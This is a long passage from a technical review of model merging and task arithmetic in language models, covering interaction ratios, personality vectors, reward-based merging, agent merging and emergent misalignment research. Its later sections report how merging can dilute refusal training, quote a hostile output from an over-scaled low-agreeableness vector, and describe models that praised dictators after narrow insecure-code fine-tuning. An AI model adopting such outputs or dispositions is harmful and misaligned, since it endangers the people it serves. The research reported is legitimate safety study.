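These results seem to contradict Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, who found that CLIP's accuracy drops when the linearized model replaces the real one. Zhou, Chen and colleagues answer that they claim only approximate linearity, and for the real network rather than the linearized one. That is a fair answer, but it makes the size of the error important, and cosine similarity can be high even when the error is large compared with what fine-tuning changed. Suppose the base model's features for some input are (10, 0, 0), and two fine-tuned models have (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which average to (10, 0.5, 0.5). A merged model with features (10, 0, 0) would have lost everything that either model learned. Its cosine similarity to the average would still be 0.998, higher than the 0.990 between the two fine-tuned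 models. The hybrid CLIP model is better evidence because it was tested on the tasks themselves.

One remedy is to subtract the base model's features first and compare only the changes. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, using Llama 2 models fine-tuned for maths, programming and translation. When they gave a single layer, or only its attention part, the same input each time, the change after merging was close to the sum of the separate changes. The whole model was clearly less linear. Each of its layers receives the altered output of the layers before it, so small departures from linearity can build up.

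Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, also found Cross-Task Linearity in a Qwen model, with cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.98. But the similarities were about equally high for every pair of tasks, including pairs whose effects on the output were far from additive.

### Measuring interaction in the output

Zhu is also the first author of *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, the most direct test of additivity so far. The study measures interaction in the probabilities that a merged language model gives to the next token (a word or piece of a word). For each pair of task vectors, Zhu and colleagues did the following:

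1. They built a grid of models θ0 + ατA + βτB, with α and β each taking the seven values 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.2. The edges of the grid, where α or β is zero, contain the base model and the single-vector models. The other 36 models contain both vectors.
2. For each of those 36, they predicted the logits by adding the logits of the two single-vector models with the same coefficients and subtracting the base model's. They then converted the result to probabilities.
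3. They measured the distance between the merged model's real probabilities and the predicted ones. This is the interaction.
4. They measured the distance between the merged model's probabilities and the base model's, which is how far merging moved the output.
5. They averaged both distances over all prompts and all 36 models, and divided the first average by the second. This is the interaction ratio.

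The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two sets of probabilities with their average. It is zero when the sets are identical and at most about 0.69.

For example, suppose there are only two possible next words. The base model gives the first a probability of 0.5, and vectors A and B each raise it to 0.8 when applied alone. Either vector therefore raises the odds from 1 to 4. Adding the two changes in logits multiplies the odds by 4 twice, so the predicted odds with both vectors are 16, or a probability of 0.94. Adding the gains in probability would instead give 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.1, which is impossible, so no merged model could be additive on that scale.

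If the real merged model gives the word a probability of 0.90, the interaction is 0.0029 and the distance from the base model is 0.102, so the ratio is about 3%. If it gives 0.87, the ratio is about 9%. These percentages understate how far the model is from the prediction, because for small differences this divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. At 0.87, for example, the logit has risen by only about 69% of the predicted amount. The ratio also doesn't show whether the merged model undershot or overshot the prediction.

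Unlike the test for Cross-Task Linearity, the ratio leaves out any nonlinearity in a single vector's own effect. Zhu and colleagues also rescaled the vectors to the same length, since a short vector might seem more additive only because it hardly changes the model. Their main results were similar without rescaling.

The vectors came from LoRA fine-tuning, mostly of the 1.5-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, with 3,000 examples per task and three random seeds. The tests used 60 prompts of each kind and measured only the first token of the answer.

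### The result depends on the prompt

The main comparison was between two merges that contain the same code vector. One adds a vector trained on maths problems and the other a vector trained on safe responses. These were the interaction ratios, in per cent:

| Prompts | Code + maths | Code + safety |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 2.5 | 8.5 |
| General instructions | 1.7 | 9.3 |
| Safety | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Maths | 2.9 | 3.0 |

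On code prompts, the ratio for code + safety was 6.0 points higher than for code + maths, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 7.9. On maths prompts, the difference was 0.1 points. The weights are the same for both kinds of prompt, so no single number computed from two task vectors can describe how additive they are on every kind of input. This counts against simple measures such as cosine similarity and the share of sign conflicts. Zhu and colleagues report that such measures failed to predict the ratios of new pairs.

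The small difference in the ratio on maths prompts is less informative than it looks, because the interaction itself was 2.4 times as large for code + safety as for code + maths. The ratio barely changed because the code + safety merge also moved the output about 2.3 times as far from the base model. On code prompts, the interaction was 4.7 times as large, but the output moved only 1.4 times as far.

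The team repeated the comparison on other models. The table shows by how many points the ratio for code + safety exceeded the ratio for code + maths:

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 0.5B, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| General instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| Safety | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.9 | – | – |
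| Maths | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – | – |

On code and instruction prompts, the difference was positive for every model and every seed. It also appeared with full fine-tuning, though it was smaller, so it isn't a by-product of LoRA. Three seeds are enough to check that the direction is consistent, but too few to say much about how the size varies between training runs.

Small model size doesn't seem to explain the departure from additivity. If two skills interacted because the model had too little room for both, the departure should shrink in larger models, but on code and instruction prompts it was largest in the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. Yadav and colleagues had found that larger models keep more of their experts' performance after merging. The two findings are compatible, since a model can depart further from the additive prediction and still get more answers right. But 8 billion weights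 is small by current standards, and nobody has yet published this measurement for a much larger model.

### Predicting new pairs

Having seen the results for maths, code, instruction-following and safety, Zhu and colleagues wrote down predictions about two new tasks before training on them. The new tasks were summarising news articles and translating English into French. They expected high interaction when either was paired with safety or instruction-following, a middling amount with code, and little with maths. These were the interaction ratios, averaged over six kinds of prompt:

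| Pair | Prediction | Ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety + translation | High | 16.6 |
| Instructions + summarising | High | 11.0 |
| Instructions + translation | High | 10.4 |
| Safety + summarising | High | 9.4 |
| Code + summarising | Middle | 11.1 |
| Code + translation | Middle | 7.1 |
| Maths + summarising | Low | 8.5 |
| Maths + translation | Low | 6.1 |

Each of the four "high" pairs had a higher ratio than each of the two "low" pairs, so all eight of these predictions were right. The closest comparison was 9.4% against 8.5%. The high pairs had a higher ratio than the middle pairs in only five of eight comparisons.

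The eight correct predictions are weaker evidence than eight independent ones would be, because the comparisons share the same few trained models. Zhu and colleagues calculated that the four original tasks could be assigned to the high, middle and low groups in only 12 ways. Only their assignment gets all eight comparisons right, so the probability of doing this by luck is 1 in 12. They recorded the predictions in their own dated files, not in a public registry.

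The predictions also held only for some types of prompt. All eight were right on each of the instruction, safety and summarising prompts. Six were right on translation prompts, four on code prompts, as expected from guessing, and three on maths prompts. The average also doesn't show how much the ratio for a single merge can vary between prompt types. For safety + translation, it was 3.8% on maths prompts and 38.7% on summarising prompts.

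### What counts as a large ratio?

To help interpret the ratio, Zhu and colleagues also measured it in two cases where they thought they knew what it should be. In one, they paired each code vector with a random vector of the same length, and the ratio was 0.1 to 0.5%. A ratio this small is expected if random changes to the weights barely affect the output, as Ilharco and colleagues had found for CLIP and GPT-2.

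They also paired code vectors from two training runs that differed only in their random seed. The ratio averaged 9.3% on code prompts, higher than for code + safety, although they had expected it to be near zero. This is probably because two vectors for the same task change the output in the same way, so adding both resembles applying one at double strength, and doubling a weight change rarely doubles its effect exactly. For example, if a network's output is w² and each vector raises w from 1 to 1.5, each adds 1.25 to the output alone, but together they add 3 rather than 2.5.

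This can happen even when the two vectors aren't similar. On average, the cosine similarity between vectors for the same task was only 0.018 higher than between vectors for different tasks, so vectors for the same task must produce similar effects mainly through different weight changes.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the ratio rises with how closely two tasks are related, from 0.4% for a random direction to 2.5% for code + maths, 8.5% for code + safety and 9.3% for the same task. The two ends are convincing, but the middle isn't, since it requires code to be more closely related to safety than to maths, and they give no separate measure of relatedness to support that. Pairs of different tasks can also exceed the same-task figure. Summarising + translation reached 9.4% on code prompts, and some pairs went much higher on other prompts.

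### The prompt template can hide the interaction

Fine-tuning data for chat models usually has a template, a fixed wording that surrounds each request and marks where the answer should begin. Zhu and colleagues trained their vectors with the template of Alpaca, a well-known set of instructions and answers. They then took 60 programming problems from public benchmarks and presented them in three ways. These were the differences between the ratios for code + safety and code + maths:

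| Format of the same 60 problems | Difference (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No template | +6.9 | 3.7 to 10.9 |
| Alpaca, the training template | +0.3 | −0.2 to 0.9 |
| Qwen's own chat template, not used in training | +12.5 | 7.7 to 20.9 |

The difference almost disappeared in the training template. The researchers had predicted that it would also shrink in Qwen's chat template, but it was larger there than with no template. So the format used for fine-tuning hides the difference, but a chat format alone doesn't. Public prompts in general didn't hide it either. Without a template, the difference was 11.1 points on public instruction prompts, 4.0 on safety prompts and 0.4 on maths problems.

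Zhu later traced the effect to the ratio's denominator, which is the distance between the merged model's first-token probabilities and the base model's. The fine-tuned models have learned to start their answers in a particular way when they see the training template, so this distance was about 13 times as large with the template (0.32) as without it (0.025). An interaction of 0.002 would be 8% of the smaller distance but only 0.6% of the larger one. In absolute terms, the interaction was between 1 and 2.5 times as large with the template as without it.

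Whether the training template "hides" interference, as Zhu and colleagues put it, therefore depends on the question. The interaction really is a small share of merging's total effect on the output in that template. But developers often test a merged model only in that template, and a low ratio there doesn't guarantee a low ratio for prompts in another format, or for larger merges in the same format. When Zhu and colleagues merged six vectors instead of two, the ratio in the Alpaca template rose from 0.003 to 0.82.

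Zhu and colleagues recommend testing merged models on prompts without a template, drawn from the kinds of request that users will make. They also advise comparing a merge with another that shares one of its vectors, instead of relying on a single ratio. Their results suggest also testing with the training template, and reporting the ratio's numerator and denominator.

### Longer answers and working code

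A difference at the first token might vanish or grow as the model keeps writing, so the researchers also gave the models reference answers and measured their predictions at every token. On public programming problems, code + safety still had the higher ratio, by 3.7 points. On public maths problems, the difference was 1.9 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 2.9, so the near-zero result for maths applies only to the first token. Because the models were reading correct answers, this test doesn't show what happens when they continue from their own mistakes.

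Zhu and colleagues also had the models write complete programs for 542 problems and ran the programs. They applied the four-model formula to the share of problems solved and compared the absolute size of the interaction in the two merges. On one benchmark, the interaction was 4.1 percentage points larger for code + safety, with an interval from −2.4 to 12.6. On the other, the difference was −0.1 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 2.4.

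They describe such benchmarks as blind to the interaction, but that claim is stronger than these results support. The first interval includes both zero and a difference of 12 points. The formula combines four scores, each with its own random error, so estimating the interaction takes far more problems than comparing two models. Walter and Belo point out that, for the same reason, medical trials with this design are often too small to detect interactions.

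It is unclear whether interaction in the output does practical harm. The useful surplus in *LoRA Soups*, if real, is also an interaction. A later section describes Zhu's attempt to repair badly merged models by removing the interaction inside the network. For the safety vectors, we know only what the models were trained on, and nobody tested whether the merged models refused harmful requests.

### Why the test fails for TIES

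Zhu and colleagues found that TIES-Merging widened the gap between the merged model and the additive prediction to between 1.4 and 7 times its size under plain addition. The gap also no longer varied with the type of prompt in the same way. TIES-Merging is meant to reduce conflicts between task vectors, so one might have expected it to lower the interaction ratio. Zhu and colleagues had recorded three predictions for this test, and all three failed.

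The additive prediction assumes that the merged model contains both vectors in full, but a TIES merge contains only parts of them. In this test, TIES moved the output only 40 to 70% as far from the base model as addition did, so the prediction was too large even without any interaction. A perfectly linear network, which has no interaction, would also fail the test. In the linear example at the end of the section on TIES, the method left task A with a fifth of its effect, and the whole shortfall came from the merging method. A fair test would need a prediction that accounts for what TIES does to the vectors, which Zhu and colleagues leave to future work.

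## Do dispositions combine the way skills do?

A merged model can keep two skills by using each on its own inputs. This rarely works for dispositions, because they apply to almost every prompt. Caution and agreeableness, for example, should both show in medical advice, code and small talk. Weight disentanglement doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with a maths question in French, which needs both skills at once. The result depends on how the two effects combine on the same input.

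Dispositions are also harder to score than skills. There is no correct amount of extraversion, for example, so normalized accuracy has no obvious counterpart. Researchers instead ask whether a disposition gets stronger in step with its scaling coefficient. Some dispositions also exclude each other. A model can be good at both maths and French, but it can't be very blunt and very tactful in the same sentence, so merging can at best produce a chosen compromise. The code and safety measurements in the previous section don't show whether dispositions combine the way skills do, because nobody scored how cautious the merged model was.

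### Five personality traits in one model

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, worked with the Big Five, the traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. They fine-tuned ten copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights, each on 10,000 dialogues showing either a high or a low level of one trait. Subtracting the base model's weights from each copy's weights gave ten task vectors.

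To measure a trait, they interviewed each model with a standard personality questionnaire of 44 questions and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of 400 answers, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those of human raters. The table shows each trait's score after adding or subtracting that trait's own vector at full strength:

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
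|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.24 | 3.65 | 2.80 | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Base + high vector | 5.00 | 4.89 | 4.48 | 4.69 | 4.38 |
| Base + low vector | 2.06 | 2.02 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| Base − high vector | 2.28 | 2.76 | 1.35 | 2.60 | 1.30 |
| Base − low vector | 3.44 | 3.22 | 2.75 | 3.60 | 1.75 |

Adding a vector always moved the trait in the intended direction. Sun and colleagues then varied the scaling coefficient from 0.1 to 2, and the trait score correlated with it at above 0.9. Agreeableness ranged from 1.1 to 4.9. Coefficients above 1 made a trait stronger than in the fine-tuned model. At a coefficient of 1, the low-agreeableness model wrote that it was interested only in people who could help it achieve its goals. At 2, it wrote that it would "discard you like the trash you are". Its general ability to follow instructions stayed about the same.

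For the five-trait test, the team chose either the high or the low vector for each trait, which gives 32 combinations, and added all five vectors with the same coefficient. Instruction-following got worse once the five coefficients summed to more than 2, so they used 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, for a total of 128 merged models. They then calculated the correlation between the intended and the measured strength of each trait. They also had each model describe itself in 300 words and counted words associated with each trait. These are the average correlations over the five traits:

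| Method | Llama, interview | Llama, word counts | Qwen2.5 7B, interview | Qwen2.5 7B, word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | 0.575 | 0.180 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| Addition with DARE | 0.646 | 0.304 | 0.613 | 0.242 |
| TIES | 0.577 | 0.209 | 0.313 | 0.103 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.623 | 0.282 | 0.608 | 0.248 |
| Describing the personality in a prompt | 0.834 | 0.289 | 0.883 | 0.364 |

In the interviews, a prompt controlled the five traits much better than any merge did. The gap was smaller on word counts, where addition with DARE slightly beat prompting on Llama.

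Sun and colleagues attribute the fall from above 0.9 to 0.575 to interference between the vectors. That is plausible, but the two figures aren't comparable. The single-trait test used coefficients up to 2 and the five-trait test stopped at 0.4, and a narrower range lowers a correlation because random variation in the scores then counts for more. The correlation can also fall when the effects add perfectly. Suppose that each vector changes each of the other four traits half as much as its own. The other four vectors together then cause as much variation in a trait's score as its own vector does, and the correlation is

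1 / √(1 + 4 × 0.5²) ≈ 0.71

without any interaction. To separate these explanations, one would have to measure all five traits after adding each vector alone, then compare the sums with the merged models' scores.

DARE improved on plain addition for nine of the ten combinations of trait and model in the interviews, so its benefit is probably real. But the benefit is hard to explain, because DARE leaves the expected sum of the vectors unchanged.

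### High and low vectors are not mirror images

If low extraversion were simply the opposite of high extraversion, the two vectors would have a cosine similarity of −1. Sun and colleagues instead found similarities above 0.3 across the ten vectors, opposed pairs included. The scores after subtraction point the same way. Subtracting the high vector lowered every trait, as intended, but subtracting the low vector lowered every trait too. (The text of the paper states that it raised them, which the published scores contradict.)

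A simple model would account for this. Write the two vectors for one trait as

τhigh = s + t
τlow = s − t

where t is specific to the trait and s is what the two vectors share. All ten datasets trained the model to chat in the manner of a person, so s probably contains that. After subtraction, the answers included disclaimers that an AI has no feelings, which could earn a low rating on any trait. The trait-specific part still worked as expected, because for all five traits, subtracting the low vector left a higher score than subtracting the high one.

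If s and t are orthogonal and each pair of vectors fits this model, their cosine similarity is

(|s|² − |t|²) / (|s|² + |t|²)

so a similarity of 0.3 means that the shared part makes up 65% of each vector's squared length. If all five traits have the same shared part, adding five vectors at 0.4 applies each trait at 0.4 but the shared part at 2.0. This might explain why instruction-following held up for single vectors with coefficients up to 2, and for five vectors until their coefficients summed to more than 2.

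Subtracting one vector from the other removes the shared part, since τhigh − τlow = 2t. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive their vectors from the differences between models trained on contrasting writing styles. They report that users can adjust the strength of a style this way and control several aspects of style at once.

The personality results are also a reason to test negation in both directions. Negation made GPT-2 less toxic, but testing only for a lower score can't show which part of the vector lowered it.

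Combining a personality with a skill may be easier than combining personalities. Sun and colleagues took a public version of Llama adapted to Korean, scaled its task vector by 0.6, and added trait vectors scaled by 1.4. Although the trait vectors came from English dialogues, the high-extraversion vector raised the extraversion score in Korean from 3.15 to 4.44, and the low-extraversion vector lowered it slightly, to 3.00. The merged model was slightly worse at following instructions in Korean. On maths problems, the personality models' internal features hardly differed from the base model's, so a personality may influence the model on fewer inputs than one would expect of a disposition.

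### Merging models trained on different rewards

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model to produce outputs that get a high score, called the reward. For chat models, the reward often comes from a second network that predicts which answers people prefer. Different rewards encourage different dispositions, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and people disagree about the right balance. Training a new model for every balance would take a lot of compute.

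Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed training one copy of a model on each reward, all from the same pretrained weights, and averaging the results:

(1 − λ)θ1 + λθ2 = θ0 + (1 − λ)τ1 + λτ2

This is task arithmetic with coefficients that sum to 1, and the user can choose λ after training. The team hypothesized that the merged model's score on each reward is at least the weighted average of the two models' scores. They also hypothesized that the merged models are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no model trained with the same procedure could do better on one reward without doing worse on another.

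A model with a single weight θ shows why this could work. Suppose the two rewards are −(θ − 1)² and −(θ + 1)². The specialists are at θ = 1 and θ = −1, and each scores 0 on its own reward and −4 on the other. Averaging their weights gives θ = 0, which scores −1 on both rewards, better than the specialists' average score of −2. It also maximizes the sum of the two rewards. Rame and colleagues prove approximate versions of both hypotheses for quadratic rewards under some simplifying assumptions, which are reasonable when fine-tuning has not moved the weights far.

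At λ = 0.5, each vector has half its strength, and the merge succeeds if the result is a good compromise between the dispositions. This is an easier standard than the one for skills.

Their experiments mostly supported both hypotheses. They trained a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights to write summaries, with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. They then compared the merged models with models trained directly on mixtures of the two rewards, measuring how far each set fell short of an ideal point, so lower scores are better. On news articles, merging scored 0.367 and direct training 0.340. On Reddit posts, merging scored 1.176 and direct training 1.186. In the experiment closest to testing a disposition, they trained a simulated humanoid robot to walk, with one reward that counted only speed and another that also penalised forceful movements. Averaging the risky and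 the cautious walker gave a good range of compromises, though training directly on the midpoint was slightly better.

*Personalized Soups* applied the same idea to individual users' preferences, some of which conflict. More recent work is less encouraging. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) trained Alpaca, an older chat model with 7 billion weights, at several balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. They then merged neighbouring models to reach the balances in between, for example averaging the models trained at 0.2 and 0.4 to get 0.3. This should be easy because the two models have similar objectives. But merging didn't consistently match a model trained directly for the target balance, and neither did using the nearest existing model. They trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

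Tsoi and Dönmez also found that two dispositions can seem to conflict because of how researchers measure them. In data with human ratings, the more helpful answer was the less correct one in only 2.7% of pairs, and training improved both qualities whatever the balance between them. Helpfulness and brevity conflicted in 77% of pairs, and training showed a clear trade-off between them. In data with ratings from GPT-4, helpfulness and truthfulness mostly agreed, yet every trained model scored lower on truthfulness than the model it started from. The trained models had begun to write very long, repetitive answers. When the researchers blocked the repetition, both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. For comparison, typical scores in the human-rated data were 0.6 to 0.7 on the same scale.

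Shared pretraining still matters. *LEMUR* (2026) describes two controllers for a simulated running robot, trained from the same initial weights for two teachers with similar preferences. One teacher weighted two goals 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, but averaging the controllers gave poor compromises. This is likely because each controller had learned to run independently of the other, while the models in *Rewarded soups* shared their pretraining. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) cautions that when the specialists differ a lot, the merged model may do badly on every reward.

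In theory, training on mixed rewards with fixed weights can rule out some compromises. Suppose the only available models score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two rewards. Whatever the weights, one of the first two models has a weighted average of at least 5, while the third always has 4, so training never favours the even compromise. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) also applies this criticism to merging with fixed weights. But merging averages the models' parameters instead of selecting a model by its weighted reward, so it could in principle reach the compromise, though this isn't guaranteed.

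### Merging agents

Developers also use RL to train agents, models that carry out tasks through actions such as writing code or calling other software. Training one agent on several kinds of task requires running all the simulated environments at the same time, so merging agents trained separately is an attractive alternative.

*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (Yuan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined three public agents trained from the same Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights. Training noticeably changed 3.2% of the weights in the coding agent, 46.2% in an agent that uses software tools and 54.3% in one that works with long documents. Averaging the three vectors therefore shrinks many changes that are found in only one agent.

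Their method, RAM, averages the changes to each weight over only the agents that changed it. This is similar to the disjoint mean in TIES, but without trimming or sign election. A variant, RAM+, also enlarges the changes that only one agent made, by up to 20%. On average over 12 tests, plain addition scored 58.3, TIES 60.0, addition with DARE 63.3, RAM 64.8 and RAM+ 66.6. The specialists averaged 64.4 on their own tests, 2.2 points below RAM+, but about half of that gap comes from one test of tool use, where RAM+ scored 70.8% and the specialist 58.3%. All the scores on that test are multiples of 1/24, so it probably has 24 questions, which would make the difference three questions.

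RAM+ had no clear advantage in McClendon's test with simulated apps, where it completed 15.5% of the tasks, slightly more than TIES and slightly fewer than joint training. Those agents used LoRA, which changed largely the same weights in each of them, so RAM+ had few unique changes to preserve. The merged agents passed 45 to 46% of the checks within each task on average, compared with 54% for the jointly trained agent. McClendon warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because each agent was trained only once.

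Both studies measured skills, and neither tested how dispositions merge, such as an agent's tendency to give up easily or to ask before it deletes a file.

### What happens to safety training

Safety training gives a chat model dispositions such as refusing to help with crimes. Song and Zheng list safety alignment as a main application of merging, but merging can also weaken it. The studies described here offer little direct evidence of how often that happens.

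How merging affects safety training depends on which weights contain it. If every specialist starts from a chat model that already has safety training, it is part of the base weights θ0, and only the specialists' own changes can damage it. If one specialist has the safety training and the others come straight from a raw pretrained model, averaging weakens it. Suppose a raw model refuses a harmful request 5% of the time and safety training raises this to 95%, which moves the logit of refusing from about −3 to +3. Averaging the safety-trained model with three others keeps a quarter of the safety vector. If the effect on the logit is proportional and the other vectors don't affect refusals, the logit rises only to −1.5, so the merged model refuses just 18% of the time even though the effects add exactly.

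Ordinary benchmarks can miss such a loss. Hitit and colleagues tested only knowledge and reasoning, and Ramesh and colleagues averaged scores across five skills, which could hide a drop in safety.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the risk is real. When Tsoi and Dönmez merged helpfulness and harmlessness, the results did not reliably have the balance that direct training would have given. Sun and colleagues made an ordinary chat assistant hostile by adding one personality vector, which overrode its earlier training to be polite, while its score for following instructions stayed stable.

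### When narrow training changes the whole character

Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow set of training examples to unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts the original case, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in conversations unrelated to code. This happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

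This is a problem for task arithmetic because people label a task vector by its training data. Someone who adds a vector from fine-tuning on financial advice expects the model to answer financial questions differently, but the vector may also carry a disposition that affects the model's answers on every subject.

Nadaf tested whether the link between narrow and broad misbehaviour exists before the bad training. A Qwen2.5 chat model with 14 billion weights processed the same text twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful, so the difference in the model's internal features came from the description. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference for each of four subjects, including code and sport. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 657 times as much as random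 ones would.

The next step was to remove or add these "persona" directions in the features, with these results:

| Experiment | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Train on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Train on bad advice, with persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Train on bad advice, with random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No bad training, persona directions added while the model answers | up to 45.4% |

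So the original chat model already contained something that could produce broad misalignment, and the effect of the bad training depended on it. But removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, as its score for giving bad advice in the subject it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. The method therefore may not have separated a bad disposition from the ability to play a bad character.

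Editing the weights was much less effective. When Nadaf prevented the weight updates from moving along the same directions, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. Three edits after training also failed. One subtracted the persona component from the finished task vector, but that component was only 0.3% of the vector, and misalignment did not fall. After another edit, adding the persona directions to the features brought the behaviour back as strongly as in an unedited model. All three edits used the same method to translate feature directions into weight directions, and the results were a poor match for the changes that training makes, so a better method might work.

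Nadaf also tested addition directly by training four LoRA updates, each on bad data from a different subject, and adding them together. The merged model's log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose by 115.6. Three of the four updates each produced a larger rise alone. If the four effects had added exactly, the merged model's rise would have been roughly four times as large. A model trained on all four subjects together, with the same total amount of data, had a rise of 128.2.

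This could mean that all four updates strengthen the same persona, so that adding more than one makes little difference. In support of this, the features of three public models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had changed in almost the same direction. But harmless training data from four subjects produced a rise of 115.2, so most of the rise is unrelated to misalignment. The comparison with joint training also depends on the measure. When Nadaf subtracted the rise in the log-probability of well-behaved answers, the jointly trained model scored 9.2 below the merged one instead of 12.6 above it.

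These results give reason not to treat each disposition as a separate vector that one can add or delete. The vectors for bad medical and bad financial advice may change many of the same things, even though they look like two skills with separate inputs. The evidence comes from one model of modest size, in which the original effect was weak. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for the harmless security-course version. Betley and colleagues had found the reverse.

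How far misalignment spreads may also depend on how well the model knows the task. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned a model on misaligned answers from one domain of an artificial dataset and measured the effect in the others. Misalignment spread further for tasks the model had learned well, though the comparison covers only six tasks. The paper suggests that the model uses the same computations for a well-learned task in every domain, so changing them in one domain changes them in all. If so, a vector trained in one domain is most likely to affect other domains when it changes something the model already does well.

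## What does interference reveal about how skills are stored?

If merging damages two skills, it is natural to suspect that the model keeps them in the same place. But researchers disagree about what tasks have to share before they interfere, and some experiments suggest that they need not share anything. The main explanations lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What one would expect |
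|---|---|
| The tasks change the same weights | Training each task on separate weights prevents the damage |
| The tasks change the same directions within a weight matrix | The angles between the weight changes predict the damage |
| The tasks need incompatible internal representations | Differences between the specialists' representations predict the damage |
| The vectors' separate effects add up to too large a change | Shrinking the vectors repairs the merge, but removing the interaction doesn't |

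More than one of these can be true. For example, a vector that pushes the model too far will also change its internal representations a lot.

### Separate weights don't prevent interference

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) tested the idea that tasks compete for weights in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*. They gave each of the eight CLIP tasks a separate, randomly chosen eighth of the weights and trained only those. No two tasks changed the same weight, so the task vectors were exactly orthogonal and had no sign conflicts.

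Using separate weights for each task did not improve the merged model. Its normalized accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 77.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Merging kept about 49% of the improvement over the base model with separate weights and 52% with shared ones. Sharing individual weights therefore explains almost none of the loss in this test. The tasks may still interfere with each other in other ways, because their weights were scattered through the same matrices and so acted on the same inputs and outputs.

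### Recovering a skill with a mask

In the experiment with separate weights, one can restore any specialist by deleting the other tasks' changes from the merged model. Wang and colleagues asked whether something similar is possible after ordinary fine-tuning, when every task has changed nearly every weight. They added up all the task vectors to get τsum. For each task t, they then made a mask, which keeps the merged change at some weights and resets the others to their base values. The mask keeps weight i if

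|τt,i| ≥ c × |τsum,i − τt,i|

The left side is the size of the task's own change, and the right side is the combined change from the other tasks, multiplied by a number c. With c = 1, the rule picks whichever option is closer to the specialist's weight. If the task changed a weight by 0.5 and the others changed it by −0.1 in total, keeping the merged change of 0.4 is better than resetting it to zero. If the task's change was 0.1 and the others' was 0.6, resetting is better. The team chose c for each task using validation data.

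These were the normalized accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Tasks | Merged | Merged, with a mask for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 8 | 76.5 | 99.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 20 | 66.8 | 99.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 20 | 78.0 | 98.9 |
| T5-large | 11 | 81.8 | 96.2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that merging doesn't erase what the model learned for each task, and that the other tasks' changes stop the model from using it. This is probably right, but the masks exaggerate how much of the information is in the merged weights. Making a mask requires the task's own vector, and each ViT-B/32 mask contains about 90 million yes-or-no choices, so some of the recovered skill may come from those choices. One comparison suggests that the choices alone aren't enough: masks that kept the merged change only where the task's own changes were largest also came from the task's own vector, but they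 reached 82.1% with 20 tasks, well short of 99.2%. A stricter control would apply a task's mask to a merged vector that doesn't include that task.

The masks don't establish Wang and colleagues' further conclusion that different tasks mostly use different weights. The DARE experiments showed that a language model can often keep a skill with only a random tenth of its weight changes, suitably enlarged, so many different sets of weights can be enough for the same skill. Each mask selects one such set, and the rule for choosing it is designed to favour weights that the other tasks changed little.

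Wang and colleagues also used the masks to build a single model for all tasks, keeping only the merged changes that at least two tasks' masks had selected. Removing the changes selected for just one task or for none raised accuracy on 20 tasks from 60.6% to 65.4% with ViT-B/32 and from 74.0% to 78.9% with ViT-L/14. Apparently a change that helps one task can disturb many others even at weights that they don't rely on. If tasks mainly competed for weights, the changes selected for just one task would be the safest to keep, because no other task needs those weights. The method was less useful after TIES-Merging, where it lowered accuracy slightly with ViT-B/32, perhaps because TIES had already removed many harmful changes.

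### Can angles predict interference?

Tasks can also interfere when they use the same directions within a weight matrix. Crisostomi takes overlapping singular vectors as a sign that tasks share features, which then interfere in a merge. Separating those directions in CLIP produces large gains, which supports this view.

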